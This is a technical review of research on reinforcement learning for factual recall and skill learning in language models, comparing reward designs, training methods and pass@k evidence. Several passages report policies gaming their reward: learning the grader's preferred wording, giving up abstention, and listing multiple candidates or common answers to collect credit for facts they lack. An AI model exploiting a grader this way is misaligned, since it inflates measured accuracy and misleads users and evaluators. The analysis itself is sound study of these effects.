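These are the closed-book SimpleQA results for Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA-trained models. They show how a confidence reward affects a model's answers when it mostly can't produce the facts asked for.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Binary | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness minus the Brier score | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
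| SimpleQA | Binary | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness minus the Brier score | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

On SimpleQA, the confidence reward made the model much less overconfident but no more accurate. One question was who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (the correct answer is Annick Bricaud). The model trained with the binary reward answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence. The model trained with the confidence reward answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, and noted that this was not a well-known name in the field.

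Even 25% was too high for such a question. The model's average Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.24, worse than the score of about 0.11 it would have received by stating 12% for every answer. The true accuracy may be below 12%, because a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, graded the answers. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-7B got no more than 5.4% of SimpleQA right.

A group of eight wrong answers can still teach the policy to lower its confidence. If seven rollouts state 90% and one states 20%, their rewards are -0.81 and -0.04. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are -0.10 for each of the seven and +0.67 for the eighth. The update makes low confidence more likely, but it also reinforces the wrong name in the eighth rollout, and the rewards contain no information about the right name.

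The reward can even weaken the incentive to find a rare correct answer. At the same stated confidence *q*, a correct answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one. Once the policy has learned to state 1% confidence on a question, the difference is only 0.02, compared with 1 under binary reward. Dividing by the standard deviation would increase it again, but Damani and colleagues omitted that step. Another remedy is to give 2 for correctness instead of 1. This raises the difference to 1.02, and the policy still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly. Neither change helps if no rollout contains the right answer.

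### Using the stated probability

It is unclear whether people act on these probabilities. Bani-Harouni and colleagues say that calibrated confidence helps users decide when to trust an answer and when to check it, but they support this with measurements of models, not users. Someone who overlooks the "25%" after Schiedek's name still gets a wrong answer.

A system can withhold answers whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold, so it does not rely on the user to notice low confidence. One model can then serve users with different thresholds without further training.

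This works only if answers given with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time on the questions people ask. A developer can correct miscalibrated confidence by fitting a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy on questions with known answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach did this with 500 HotpotQA questions, but on other question sets the average calibration error was still about 0.27 for both their model and the one from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The questions used to fit the curve should therefore resemble those the system will be asked.

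Some miscalibration can be detected without knowing the correct answers. If a question has only one correct answer, the confidences for different answers to it shouldn't add up to more than 100%. When Damani and colleagues sampled their model repeatedly, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other data sets. Even so, weighting each sampled answer by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

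## Using reward to improve recall of known facts

Rewarding stated confidence makes a model's errors easier to spot but leaves its accuracy about the same. A plain binary reward can raise accuracy considerably if the model has stored many of the facts but fails to produce them. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang et al.) reports gains of 13 to 16 percentage points on Natural Questions, even though the training questions didn't cover the tested facts. Some of that gain probably doesn't come from better recall, because the same training also teaches a model to phrase answers as the grader expects and to stop abstaining.

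### Direct answers without reasoning

Yang and colleagues told each model to reply with a single name or phrase and no reasoning, so higher scores were unlikely to come from reasoning out the answers. They trained on each dataset separately, using 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, 10,000 from TriviaQA, 5,000 from PopQA and 2,000 from SimpleQA.

To find facts that appeared in both the training and test sets, they compared each test question with the ten most similar training questions, and a judge model decided whether any of those asked for the same fact about the same subject. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. Test questions that shared only an answer with a training question stayed in. For example, a training question could ask who created Hermione Granger and a test question could ask who wrote *Harry Potter*, so a policy might score by learning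 that J. K. Rowling is a common answer. But supervised fine-tuning on the same answers slightly lowered Llama's score on Natural Questions, so shared answers probably explain little of its gain.

They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and two other methods:

- Preference training (Direct Preference Optimization) uses pairs of answers, here the reference answer and the model's most common wrong one. It raises the probability of the first relative to the second.
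- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws five answers per question from the current model, keeps one correct answer if there is any, and trains on it as if it were the reference. The cycle then repeats, up to 15 times.

The table shows the percentage of test questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
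| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Preference training | 64.4 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 65.2 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

Reinforcement learning also did best on the first three sets for OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. But on PopQA, supervised fine-tuning achieved 73% to 96% of reinforcement learning's gain, depending on the model. PopQA's questions cover a few kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a song's genre, so a model may improve on new questions just by learning what sort of answer each kind requires. Natural Questions is more varied, so its results are better evidence of a change in recall.

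On SimpleQA, no method helped. Llama's fall from 5.4% to 4.7% amounts to 15 questions out of 2,192, which could be chance.

The gains didn't shrink as model size increased. Training raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on Natural Questions from 34.6% to 49.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 34.1% after training, about the same as the 72B model before training.

Yang and colleagues found that extra sampling could not replace training. Taking the most common of 32 answers from an untrained model barely raised accuracy, and using 64 answers was no better. This is expected, because voting selects the answer the model already gives most often. Prompting the untrained models to reason first helped more, but not consistently, and always less than reinforcement learning did.

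### Which questions improved

Yang and colleagues then looked at the test questions that each model got wrong under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They sorted these questions by how often the right answer had appeared in 128 random samples per question from the untrained model.

| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Share answered correctly after training |
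|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The middle row is the most informative because it covers facts the model recalled correctly in only about 10% of samples before training. After training, the model recalled them correctly 52% of the time, even though training had never rewarded it on those facts.

The last row requires a smaller change in the model. Greedy decoding can fail on a question that the model answers correctly in more than half of its samples. This can happen, for example, if the model splits its correct answers between "Sugeno", "Michio Sugeno" and "Professor Sugeno" but always words a wrong answer the same way. A small shift in probabilities would correct that.

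Better guessing could explain the result in the first row. A policy that has learned what kind of answer a question calls for will guess right more often, even about facts it hasn't stored. Testing the model on questions about events after its training data ends could show how many of these successes come from guessing.

Pass@k results for up to 256 attempts suggest that training mostly moved probability towards answers the model could already give. The trained models did about as well on one or two attempts as the untrained ones did on 16 or 32, and the gap between them narrowed greatly as the number of attempts rose towards 256. For example, if training raises the chance of answering a question correctly from 4% to 50%, two attempts after training will include a correct answer 75% of the time, about the same as 32 attempts before training (73%). With 256 attempts, a correct answer is almost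 certain both before and after training.

An untrained model given 256 guesses will sometimes produce the right answer by luck, so the narrowing doesn't show that the untrained models had stored every correct answer they produced. Whether reward can add an answer that a model lacks entirely is a separate question.

### Which training questions helped

Researchers can also sort the training questions by this count of correct samples. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equal-sized subsets of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and measured how much of the gain from training on the full data each subset produced.

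| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 0 | 83% |

The questions with no correct sample made up only about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone worked best of the three subsets. According to the paper's summary, this subset drives about 83% of the gain. But the three subsets' shares add up to 184%, so the gains from the subsets must largely overlap, and the 83% is not this subset's contribution to the full run.

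The model can learn even from questions it missed in all 128 samples, because a correct answer can still come up among a question's 40 training rollouts, as the earlier calculation showed. When one rollout in a group of five is correct, its advantage is +2, compared with +0.5 for each correct rollout when four of the five are. As the policy improves on some questions, its chances of answering the others correctly also rise, which produces more correct rollouts to reinforce. The average reward on this subset started near zero and climbed steadily for all three models.

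This makes the failure on SimpleQA harder to explain. Yang and colleagues attribute it to a scarcity of rewarded rollouts, but rewards must have been at least as scarce in the subset without a correct sample, which was no larger than SimpleQA's training set. More likely, small models lack most SimpleQA facts. The researchers tested the subset-trained models on ordinary questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Many failures on those questions concern facts the models can produce with repeated sampling, but few SimpleQA failures do. To predict whether this kind of training will help, developers should therefore check how many test failures repeated sampling can recover, as well as how often the training questions earn a reward.

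The 31% came from training on the easiest questions, which the model already answered correctly more than half the time, so few of the facts involved were hard to recall. Part of the gain may therefore come from a more general change, such as giving shorter and clearer answers.

### Training on rare facts, testing on frequent ones

Zhang and colleagues applied their search for unseen facts to PopQA to separate better recall from exposure to facts in training. They counted a question's subject and answer as appearing together if they were within 100 tokens of each other in Dolma, a large public text collection.

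1. For training, they took 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, and which Qwen3-8B got wrong three times in a row.
2. For testing, they took 208 questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times, and which the model also got wrong three times.
3. They made sure the two sets asked for different kinds of fact. Training covered directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors. The test covered composers, parents, capitals and several others.

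After GRPO, the model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly (21 questions), compared with 0.96% (2 questions) after supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 7.05% and 0.64%.

The starting score of 0% is based on only three attempts per question, so it exaggerates the gain, but the low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests the exaggeration is small.

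Guessing is a more serious problem. Of the 208 test questions, 25 asked for an occupation, a religion, a sport or a country, where a common answer is often right. If the trained policy guessed half of these correctly, they would account for more than half of its 21 successes. The reward may have encouraged guessing, since it gave full marks to any response that contained an accepted answer, even if it also listed other candidates. In training, 161 questions asked for a genre, so the policy could name common genres and earn rewards for facts it had supposedly never seen.

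The experiment shows that the gain can't have come from learning the tested facts or practising the same kinds of question. It is weaker evidence that the model recalled all of the newly correct answers from memory.

### Reasoning towards a fact

Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall a fact that it rarely gives directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues examined why reasoning helps on questions that need no deduction. They found no sign that it helped more on the few SimpleQA Verified questions that do need several steps, so breaking a problem into parts doesn't seem to be the main benefit.

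The extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless, as a test with repetitions of "Let me think." showed. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved until this filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and they never matched the results of real reasoning.

The content of the reasoning accounts for the rest, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. Gemini-2.5-Flash named the wrong tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but found the right one when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. It was also right with reasoning switched off when the researchers supplied the related facts it had recalled, without the statement that gave the answer. Filler text of the same length didn't help. Across both question sets, the facts helped much more than filler. The gap narrowed but remained when a stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer,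 so hints left in the prompt can't explain the whole effect.

Rollouts with false statements in their reasoning are less likely to end in a correct answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of rollouts with only true intermediate facts ended correctly, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false one. Question difficulty alone doesn't explain this gap, because Gekhman and colleagues also found one among rollouts for the same question. They calculated that keeping only rollouts with true facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This isn't practical, because their fact checker used web search, which could look up the answer directly. They suggest rewarding true intermediate statements in training instead, but the mixed results of *KnowRL* show that such a reward is hard to design well.

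Prompts can supply some of the structure that reasoning provides. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 to choose the meaning of each medical code from four options. In their guided prompt, they told the model to recall the code's general category and its place in the hierarchy, assess each option, and then choose.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
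| Answer only | 54.1% | 77.8% | 23.7 |
| Answer with an explanation | 63.2% | 79.0% | 15.8 |
| Guided | 71.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |

V3 must have held much of the knowledge that it failed to use under the first prompt. But the 23.7 points don't measure what reinforcement learning added, because R1 reasons internally even when the prompt asks only for an answer. The first row therefore compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't. The guided prompt also makes V3 weigh each option in turn, which may help on any multiple-choice test.

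R1's advantage seemed to grow on questions that required more steps through a hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues gave both models pairs of patent codes, asked for the closest category containing both, and scored how well the recalled path matched the true one. V3 scored higher on the shortest paths (0.87 against R1's 0.73), but R1 led from four steps onward. With only 20 questions at each length, this result is suggestive at best.

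In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt used reward to improve the model's reasoning. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. Before training, it answered 45.2% of the test questions correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score with reasoning by 1.1 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 9.9 points, to 70.0%.

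The model may not have reasoned better after training. Its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt couldn't see a consistent improvement in it. In many cases, the trained model reached the right answer sooner. For example, when asked before training who wrote the stories in *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model named Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". After training, its reasoning was just the answer, "Rudyard Kipling". That looks more like the improvement in direct recall in *Beyond Reasoning* than a new way of searching memory.

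### Better recall or better wording

Ma and Hewitt's results depend heavily on the measure. Besides exact match, they report extracted recall, which uses GPT-5-mini to pick out the single answer the model states most confidently, then checks whether that answer contains a reference answer.

| Test set | Exact match, before and after | Extracted recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
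| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points and extracted recall by 9.9. The other 17.2 points of the exact-match gain reflect a change in wording, because before training the model gave many right answers in a form that exact match rejects. The reward directly encouraged this change, since an exact match scored 1 and a longer answer that contained the reference scored 0.5. Breaking the required format lowered the reward by 0.1.

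Even the 9.9 points may include some memorised facts, since Ma and Hewitt don't describe removing facts shared by TriviaQA's training and test questions. The 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions, which the model didn't train on, is probably a better estimate of improved recall. On SimpleQA, the gain in extracted recall wasn't statistically significant.

After training only on trivia, their model also improved on mathematics problems, from 80.9% to 83.9%. When the prompt included "think step-by-step", the model scored 80.4% both before and after training. Trivia is unlikely to have taught it mathematics, so the training must also have changed something general about how it responds.

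Wording still affects the scores in *Beyond Reasoning*, though less, because a judge model accepted varied phrasing. Yang and colleagues checked the judge against human grades on 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 before and 59 after, a rise of 14, while the human graders accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The judge missed a fifth of the correct answers before training but only 8% afterwards, probably because the trained models answered more clearly.

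If those error rates held for Llama on Natural Questions, its true accuracy would have risen from about 38% to 50%, a gain of 13 points instead of 16. This correction is rough because the sample is small and mixes two models and two data sets, but it suggests that clearer wording explains perhaps a fifth of the 16-point gain.

The runs with exact match as the reward also suggest that the gain from the judge reward did not come mainly from learning the expected wording. An exact-match reward should teach that wording at least as well as a judge does, yet it raised Llama's judged accuracy by only two points, compared with 16 for the judge reward. This evidence is limited, because exact match rewards so few rollouts that the policy may have learned little at all, including the wording.

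Some of the improvement may also come from the model answering questions it used to decline. *KARL* counted abstentions separately. Under binary reward, most of Llama's gain came from questions it had previously got wrong, but Qwen's abstentions fell by more than twice as much as its correct answers rose, so its whole gain could have come from attempting more questions. *Beyond Reasoning* grades answers only as correct or incorrect, so its results don't separate questions the model used to decline from those it used to get wrong, though its instruction to name a single entity probably discouraged abstaining.

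### Fresh samples and negative feedback

Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning might come from training the model on its own current answers and from making wrong answers less likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that both matter, because rejection sampling, which uses only correct answers, produced just 18% to 44% of the gain from reinforcement learning on Natural Questions.

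Zhang and colleagues disagree about the wrong answers. They varied how often the training samples were replaced and whether wrong samples counted, using their 208 test questions.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | 0.96% |
| Own correct answers, sampled once | 2.40% |
| GRPO, sampled once | 3.37% |
| GRPO, new samples for each pass through the data | 7.69% |
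| Own correct answers, new samples for each batch | 9.62% |
| GRPO, new samples for each update | 10.1% |

Fresh samples made a large difference with or without negative feedback. The last two rows differ by one question, so negative feedback seems to add little. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from -3.9 to +4.8 points, so it could still account for almost half of GRPO's gain.

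In these papers, samples prepared before training were of little use. Preference training, which lowers the probability of a wrong answer chosen in advance, barely changed Llama's score in *Beyond Reasoning*. Ma and Hewitt got 3.7 of the 9.9 points by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on correct reasoning that it had generated before training.

The disagreement over wrong answers may come from how each paper set up rejection sampling. Yang and colleagues drew new samples only once per cycle, while Zhang and colleagues drew them for every batch. The mix of questions also differed. In *Beyond Reasoning*, the model already answered many of the training questions reliably. Rejection sampling trains on one correct answer to each of these and gives it the same weight as a rare success on a hard question. GRPO ignores a question if all five rollouts are correct. If only one is correct, that rollout gets four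 times the advantage that each correct rollout gets when four are correct. GRPO's lead may therefore come partly from this weighting rather than from making wrong answers less likely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model had failed every training question beforehand, so rejection sampling had few easy successes to train on.

To measure how much negative feedback adds, researchers could run rejection sampling on Yang and colleagues' data, drawing new samples for every batch and giving correct answers the same weights as GRPO does. If the resulting model recalled facts as well as one trained with GRPO, developers could use rejection sampling instead, which needs only ordinary supervised training code.

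## Whether reward can add new facts or skills

The gains in recall could all come from facts the models had already stored, so they don't show whether reward can also teach a model something it lacks. The evidence on that differs for facts and skills.

### The argument against new facts

The case that reward can't add a missing fact has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning reinforces an answer only if the policy samples it.
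2. A policy that lacks a fact samples the right answer no more often than chance.
3. A score of right or wrong carries very little information about the answers that the policy didn't sample.

If all three hold, the policy has to hit on the answer by luck, and its failures along the way hardly help.

Suppose the Rosenblatt question has 1,000 equally likely candidates. Picking out the right one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A guess is right with probability 0.001, so its score carries

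-0.001 × log₂ 0.001 - 0.999 × log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

The figure is so low because the score is almost certain to be "wrong". The policy needs 1,000 guesses on average to find the right name. It would need about 500 if it never repeated a wrong name, but GRPO gives zero advantage to a group of eight wrong names, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid them. One sentence in a document naming Sugeno as the winner supplies all 10 bits.

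The numbers depend heavily on how many candidates there are.

| Equally likely answers | Bits needed | Bits per scored guess | Average guesses until a hit | Groups of eight with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 2 | 0.81 | 4 | 90% |
| 50 | 5.6 | 0.14 | 50 | 15% |
| 365 (a birthday) | 8.5 | 0.027 | 365 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Suppose training draws 40 rollouts for a question with 1,000 equally likely answers. There is a 96% chance that all 40 are wrong, and their scores provide less than half a bit of information in total. Even one correct rollout probably wouldn't be enough to teach the model the answer. The odds of the right answer must rise about a thousandfold to reach a probability of 50%, and one update usually changes them far less.

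### When luck is enough

Reward can teach a model the answers to four-option questions even if it starts by guessing at random, because nearly every group of eight sampled answers contains a correct one. This is a narrow exception to the argument. The question already lists the four candidates, so the reward only has to supply the last two bits, and it supplies them only for questions in the training set. On questions about other facts, the policy would still be right 25% of the time. Even on the training questions, it may have learned only the letter of the correct option, which is no use if the options are reordered.

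Scores with more than two values carry more information. Suppose the missing fact is a three-digit number, and the reward is a third of a point for each correct digit. With the same 1,000 candidates, each score now carries about 0.98 bits, compared with 0.011 for an all-or-nothing reward, and 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one with a correct digit. A reward for each correct letter could teach the model "Sugeno" in the same way. But a developer who has the answer and wants the model to learn it could train on it directly.

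### Finding a fact or adding it

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in principle it can produce any answer. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls a question accessible only if the model's chance of answering it correctly is above a small threshold.

This blurs the line between finding a fact and adding it. Imagine two models that each name Sugeno once in 1,000 attempts. One has stored the fact but nearly always gives other names, and the other picks at random from 1,000 engineers. Both would get the same number of hits and the same advantages under GRPO, and with enough rollouts both might end up answering correctly. Training would have brought out a stored fact in the first model and added a new one to the second, but we couldn't tell the two cases apart by sampling beforehand. It is similarly unclear which of these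 explains the gains that Yang and colleagues got from training questions with no correct answer in 128 samples.

Researchers could test whether reward adds facts by rewarding invented answers to some training questions and true answers to the others. They would choose invented answers that the model initially produces as rarely as the true ones. If the model learned the true answers much faster, stored knowledge would be the likely reason. If it learned both equally fast, reward would be adding facts.

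Training can also raise the probability of answers that were never rewarded, because all answers depend on the same weights. From rewards on questions about other awards, the policy might learn to match a prize with people in the right field. If that cut the candidates for the Rosenblatt Award from 1,000 to 50, the share of groups of eight answers containing a correct one would rise from 0.8% to 15%. This works only where there is a pattern to learn. For example, learning other people's birthdays would still leave the policy with a one-in-365 chance of guessing a stranger's.

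### Mathematics before and after training

The argument is much weaker for skills. The same skill applies to many questions, so each question gives the policy another chance to learn it from a scored attempt. A policy may also be good at each step of a solution without having put the steps together.

Even so, the best-known experiments on skills showed little sign that models acquired new ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They reasoned that a model with a new skill should solve problems that the original model can't solve in any realistic number of attempts, so they used pass@k with *k* up to 1,024.

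Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Updates | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
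|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's single-attempt accuracy on the new problems nearly tripled, but it solved about 43 fewer of them when given 256 attempts at each. Pass@256 fell even on the problems it trained on.

Problem-by-problem comparisons also show almost no newly solved problems after reinforcement learning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original had not, but failed to solve four that the original had.

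Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of these it had produced at least one solution with correct reasoning. The same was true for five of six competition problems. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

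A fall in pass@256 doesn't mean that a model has lost a skill altogether. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt drops from 1% to 0.2%, its chance in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 40%, though both versions almost always fail on a single attempt. The important result for acquisition is that pass@256 didn't rise. In slides for a conference talk on the paper, Yue and colleagues report the same pattern for Magistral-medium, a much stronger model from 2025, so the pattern isn't confined to small models.

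### Longer training

One reply is that these training runs were too short or too narrow. ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) trains for much longer and takes several measures to keep the policy's answers varied, such as periodically replacing the KL penalty's reference model. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL's developers argue that reinforcement learning fails to expand a model's abilities only where pretraining was already thorough.

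Wu and colleagues tested this on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on this test, so the test is unlikely to be biased against the method.

Even if training had changed nothing, some questions would have been gained and others lost by luck, because a very rare success may turn up in one set of attempts and not in the other. Some of the 48 gains may therefore be due to luck. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the excess of losses is probably real.

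ProRL's developers seem to be right that the type of task matters. Only nine of the 48 gains were in mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle, ProRL's first version kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts. On other puzzles, a large lead disappeared with more attempts. ProRL solved 96% of a set of hard graph-colouring problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved them all with 2,048 attempts.

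Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object to the measure because an average over a mixed set of problems can hide a new skill if the problems also need other skills that the model lacks. They also argue that if a model can already solve most of its training problems occasionally, it can earn more reward by solving them reliably, without learning anything new. This second objection applies well to Yue and colleagues' run, because the original model could solve two thirds of the training problems within 256 attempts.

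### Combining functions

To test whether reward can build a new skill, Yuan and colleagues designed a task that the model couldn't have met in pretraining.

1. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names. One of them, func_16, removes repeated neighbours, so "tihess" becomes "tihes".
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems with the definition of a single function in the prompt. They then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to learn what each name meant.
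3. They divided the functions into two sets and used a variant of GRPO with a binary reward to train the model on one set.
4. They tested it on nested functions from the other set, such as func_2(func_16(*x*)), where the output of one function is the input to the next.

The table compares reinforcement learning with rejection sampling.

| Training in step 3 | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
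|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | under 25% | about 0% |
| Rejection sampling, pairs of functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of those right. It got fewer pairs right than the roughly 81% (0.9 × 0.9) expected if pairs only required applying one function after another, so it lacked the ability to combine functions. Rewarding it on pairs taught it this ability, which extended to longer chains. On chains of four functions, accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%.

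Before training on pairs, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored some of the functions. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

The pass@k results were the opposite of Yue and colleagues' pattern. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The starting model's chance of solving many of these problems must therefore have been very low, though not necessarily zero. The gap might still close with 100,000 attempts.

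The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of both tasks, then trained it with reward only on the string task. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers was 35%, compared with 17% without the reward. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

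The main weakness is that Llama's training data certainly included nested functions in ordinary code, and Llama already solved about 5% of the problems with three functions before reinforcement learning. The reward may therefore have strengthened an existing general skill of combining functions instead of creating a new one.

### Shortcuts in an artificial language

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch, so they know everything it has seen. Its pretraining data consisted of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. If one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining examples always applied one rule at a time.

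During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. Harder problems needed more steps than would fit, so the model could solve them only by finding a shorter route, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. The reward depended on the format and the final letter, not on whether each step was valid.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each. That puts its average chance of success below about 0.01%, so it would practically never have earned a reward on them. After training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easier levels. It earned its first rewards on short problems, developed shortcuts there and then used them on longer ones.

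The model first got better at single steps. Shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 updates and became more common than single steps after about 12,500. A shorter run would have shown only better use of the original rules, which supports the argument for training longer.

Rejection sampling improved the model faster at first and then levelled off. It produced many shortcuts too, but most were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this with a formula for how GRPO treats any feature of a rollout, such as a particular shortcut. The direction of the push depends on

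(share of correct rollouts with the feature) - (share of wrong rollouts with the feature).

Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the correct rollouts and both of the wrong ones. The shortcut's rate among correct rollouts minus its rate among wrong ones is 0.5 - 1 = -0.5, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection sampling discards the wrong rollouts and trains the model on the correct ones, including the one with the shortcut. Learning from wrong answers seems to matter a great deal in this task, at least, whereas the evidence on factual recall was mixed.

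Pretraining still determined what the model could learn from reward. When the pretraining data contained few steps that shortened the string, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues then increased the number of shortening steps but scattered them among steps that lengthened the string, which didn't help. The model needed to have seen several shortening steps in a row, so knowing each rule separately wasn't enough.

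The length limit makes the new skill look more impressive than it is. With more tokens, the original model might have solved the hard problems one rule at a time. It learned a shorter method, which is useful but isn't the same as learning to solve problems it couldn't solve at any length.

### Shortcuts in a larger model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They gave the logical operations meaningless names and first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. On four groups of 40 harder circuits, the model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective groups within 16 attempts, and every step in those solutions was valid.

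The table lists four shortcuts and how often the model used them correctly on new circuits where they applied. The symbols ∧, ∨, ⊕ and ¬ mean "and", "or", "exclusive or" and "not".

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning? | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| *X* ⊕ (*Y* ⊕ *Y*) → *X* | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| *X* ∧ (*Y* ⊕ ¬*Y*) → *X* | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| *X* ∨ (*Y* ⊕ *Y*) → *X* | No | 7 of 9 |
| (*X* ∧ *Y*) ∨ *X* → *X* | No | 0 of 11 |

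The variable names were different in every problem, so the model can't have memorised particular strings. It also used the third shortcut, which it had never needed in training. In the first three shortcuts, the part in brackets has the same value whatever *Y* is, so the model seems to have learned to spot such parts. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it.

Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included a good deal of logic, so the model may have recognised familiar operations behind the meaningless names. But it never used the fourth shortcut, a standard textbook rule, in 11 opportunities. If reward had only brought out textbook logic learned in pretraining, the model should have used that rule at least once. This is weak evidence that the model built the other shortcuts during training with reward, because that training gave it no particular reason to use the fourth.

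### Facts with and without parts

These results are compatible with Yue and colleagues'. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, rewarding single functions, which the model could already handle, barely changed pass@k at most difficulty levels, and only rewarding pairs of functions made a substantial difference. For reward to add a skill, the task has to require a new combination, and the policy has to find it often enough to earn some reward. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest in their slides that training on varied problems could let a model build up skills step by step.

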